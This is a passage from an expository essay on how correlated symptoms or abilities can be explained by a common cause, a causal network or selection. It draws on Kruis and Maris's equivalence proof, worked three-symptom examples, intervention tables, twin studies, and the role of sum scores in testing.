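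Levis and colleagues compare reporting PHQ-9 results as the prevalence of depression to reporting positive mammograms as the prevalence of breast cancer. The comparison is apt, except that a doctor can check a mammogram by examining tissue under a microscope. The SCID applies the criteria more carefully than the PHQ-9, but it still relies on what patients report about their symptoms. Diagnoses also vary with the type of interview. Levis and colleagues found earlier that fully scripted interviews lead to more diagnoses among people with mild symptoms, and fewer among people with severe ones, than interviews that leave room for clinical judgment.

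### Three explanations of the same data

In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) prove that, for a widely used family of models in which each symptom is either present or absent, no amount of data on symptoms can show whether they have a common cause or cause one another. They also show that a third explanation, selection, fits equally well.

Suppose a study of insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration finds the following:

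| Symptoms | Share of people |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Exactly one | 24% (8% for each symptom) |
| Exactly two | 24% (8% for each pair) |
| All three | 26% |

In the common-cause model, half the people have a disorder. Each symptom affects 80% of those with the disorder and 20% of those without it, and the symptoms are independent within each group (local independence). The share of people with all three symptoms is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%. This matches the table exactly, as do the model's figures for the other rows.

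In the **network** model, there is no disorder. The odds of having any one symptom are 4 to 13 for a person with neither of the other two, and each of the other two that is present multiplies those odds by 13/4. This gives the same four percentages.

**Selection.** The symptoms are unrelated, and each affects half the population. But the researchers recruited patients with all three symptoms and healthy volunteers with none, so people in either group were 3.25 times as likely as anyone else to enter the study. The percentages are again the same.

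A larger sample would only measure these percentages more precisely. In the general proof, Kruis and Maris start with a network in which every pair of symptoms has an equally strong connection. Each symptom *x* is 1 if present and −1 if absent, and the formula for the probability of a combination contains the exponential of a squared sum. Squaring the sum multiplies every symptom by every other, which is how the formula represents their influence on one another:

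(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 3 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

They then use an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac had applied to such models, where *a* stands for the sum:

exp(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ

On the right, *a* is not squared, so the symptoms are no longer multiplied together. Each is related only to θ, which acts as an unobserved common cause.

If some connections are stronger than others, the equivalent model may need several unobserved causes. Data on symptoms can therefore count against a single common cause, but can't rule out hidden causes. In the network of 120 symptoms, all 28 pairs of symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder were connected. A single common cause would also connect every pair, as in the three-symptom example, so these connections don't show that the symptoms influence each other. The missing connections in depression are harder to explain with a single cause,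 although some may be missing only because the method removes weak connections.

Kruis and Maris conclude that these are three interpretations of one model, and they welcome the choice because it allows more plausible explanations. For instance, they find it more realistic that symptoms of depression affect each other directly. They may well be right, but the model fits equally well under all three interpretations, so the plausibility comes from what people already know about sleep and tiredness.

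### What treatment and time can add

The explanations do predict different results from an intervention. Suppose a treatment removes insomnia from everybody in the three-symptom study and has no other direct effect.

| | Common cause | Network | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue in the whole study before treatment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fatigue among people who had no insomnia to begin with | 32% | 32% | 32% |
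| Fatigue in the whole study after treatment | 50% | 32% | 50% |

Only the last row of the table separates the network explanation from the other two. To distinguish a common cause from selection, the researchers could recruit a random sample of the population. The symptoms would still be related in that sample if they had a common cause, but not if selection was responsible.

Treatments for insomnia rarely affect only sleep. A sleeping pill can make people drowsy the next day, and therapy might also treat an underlying depression. If fatigue improves, the researchers need to show that the treatment worked by improving sleep. They could compare several treatments that improve sleep by different means.

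When an experiment isn't possible, repeated measurements can help by showing which symptom comes first. Boschloo and colleagues describe a study in which increases in negative emotions preceded increases in paranoia over the next three hours. But a common cause might produce this order by affecting one symptom sooner than the other, as influenza may cause a fever before a cough.

Studies of twins can rule out some common causes. Pettersson analysed 1,480 pairs of Swedish twins to see whether particular kinds of problems lead to more problems overall later. Identical twins have the same genes and grew up together, so genes and shared upbringing can't explain why one twin later has more problems than the other. In the whole sample, emotional problems at 13 predicted total problems at 16 with a coefficient of 0.22, but within identical pairs this fell to 0.00, which suggests that genes or family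 background explained the link. For behavioural problems over the same period, the coefficient was 0.14 in the whole sample and 0.18 within identical pairs. Neither result is conclusive, because the estimates within pairs are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.07 respectively.

### From correlated signs to one cause

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* applies the network model to mental abilities, which tend to occur together, as symptoms do. A child who reads well can learn more from a mathematics book, and one who is good at mathematics may enjoy school more and read more. Reading and arithmetic scores would then correlate even if no general intelligence caused both. Likewise, the general factor in language models' benchmark scores need not be a single ability that produces them.

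Selection can also mislead people who study abilities. If a researcher tests only a school's highest and lowest sets, skills that are unrelated in the school as a whole may look closely related.

Someone can also use a total score without claiming that it has a single cause. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues describe a view on which skill at addition is just how many of all possible addition problems a person can solve, and a test is a sample of the possible problems. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* defends totals on statistical grounds and notes that the common-cause interpretation isn't part of the statistical model.

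A total score may be enough for a school to predict next year's marks, or for a clinic to identify who is likely to need help, but it is not enough for choosing what to teach or treat. If pupils' marks in word problems and charts are both low because they can't calculate percentages, lessons on percentages should raise both. If the marks are low because poor reading makes word problems hard, and failing at those has put pupils off practising charts, the school should start with reading. The school could find out which explanation is right by randomly assigning pupils to lessons in reading or percentages, then testing both groups on word problems and charts.
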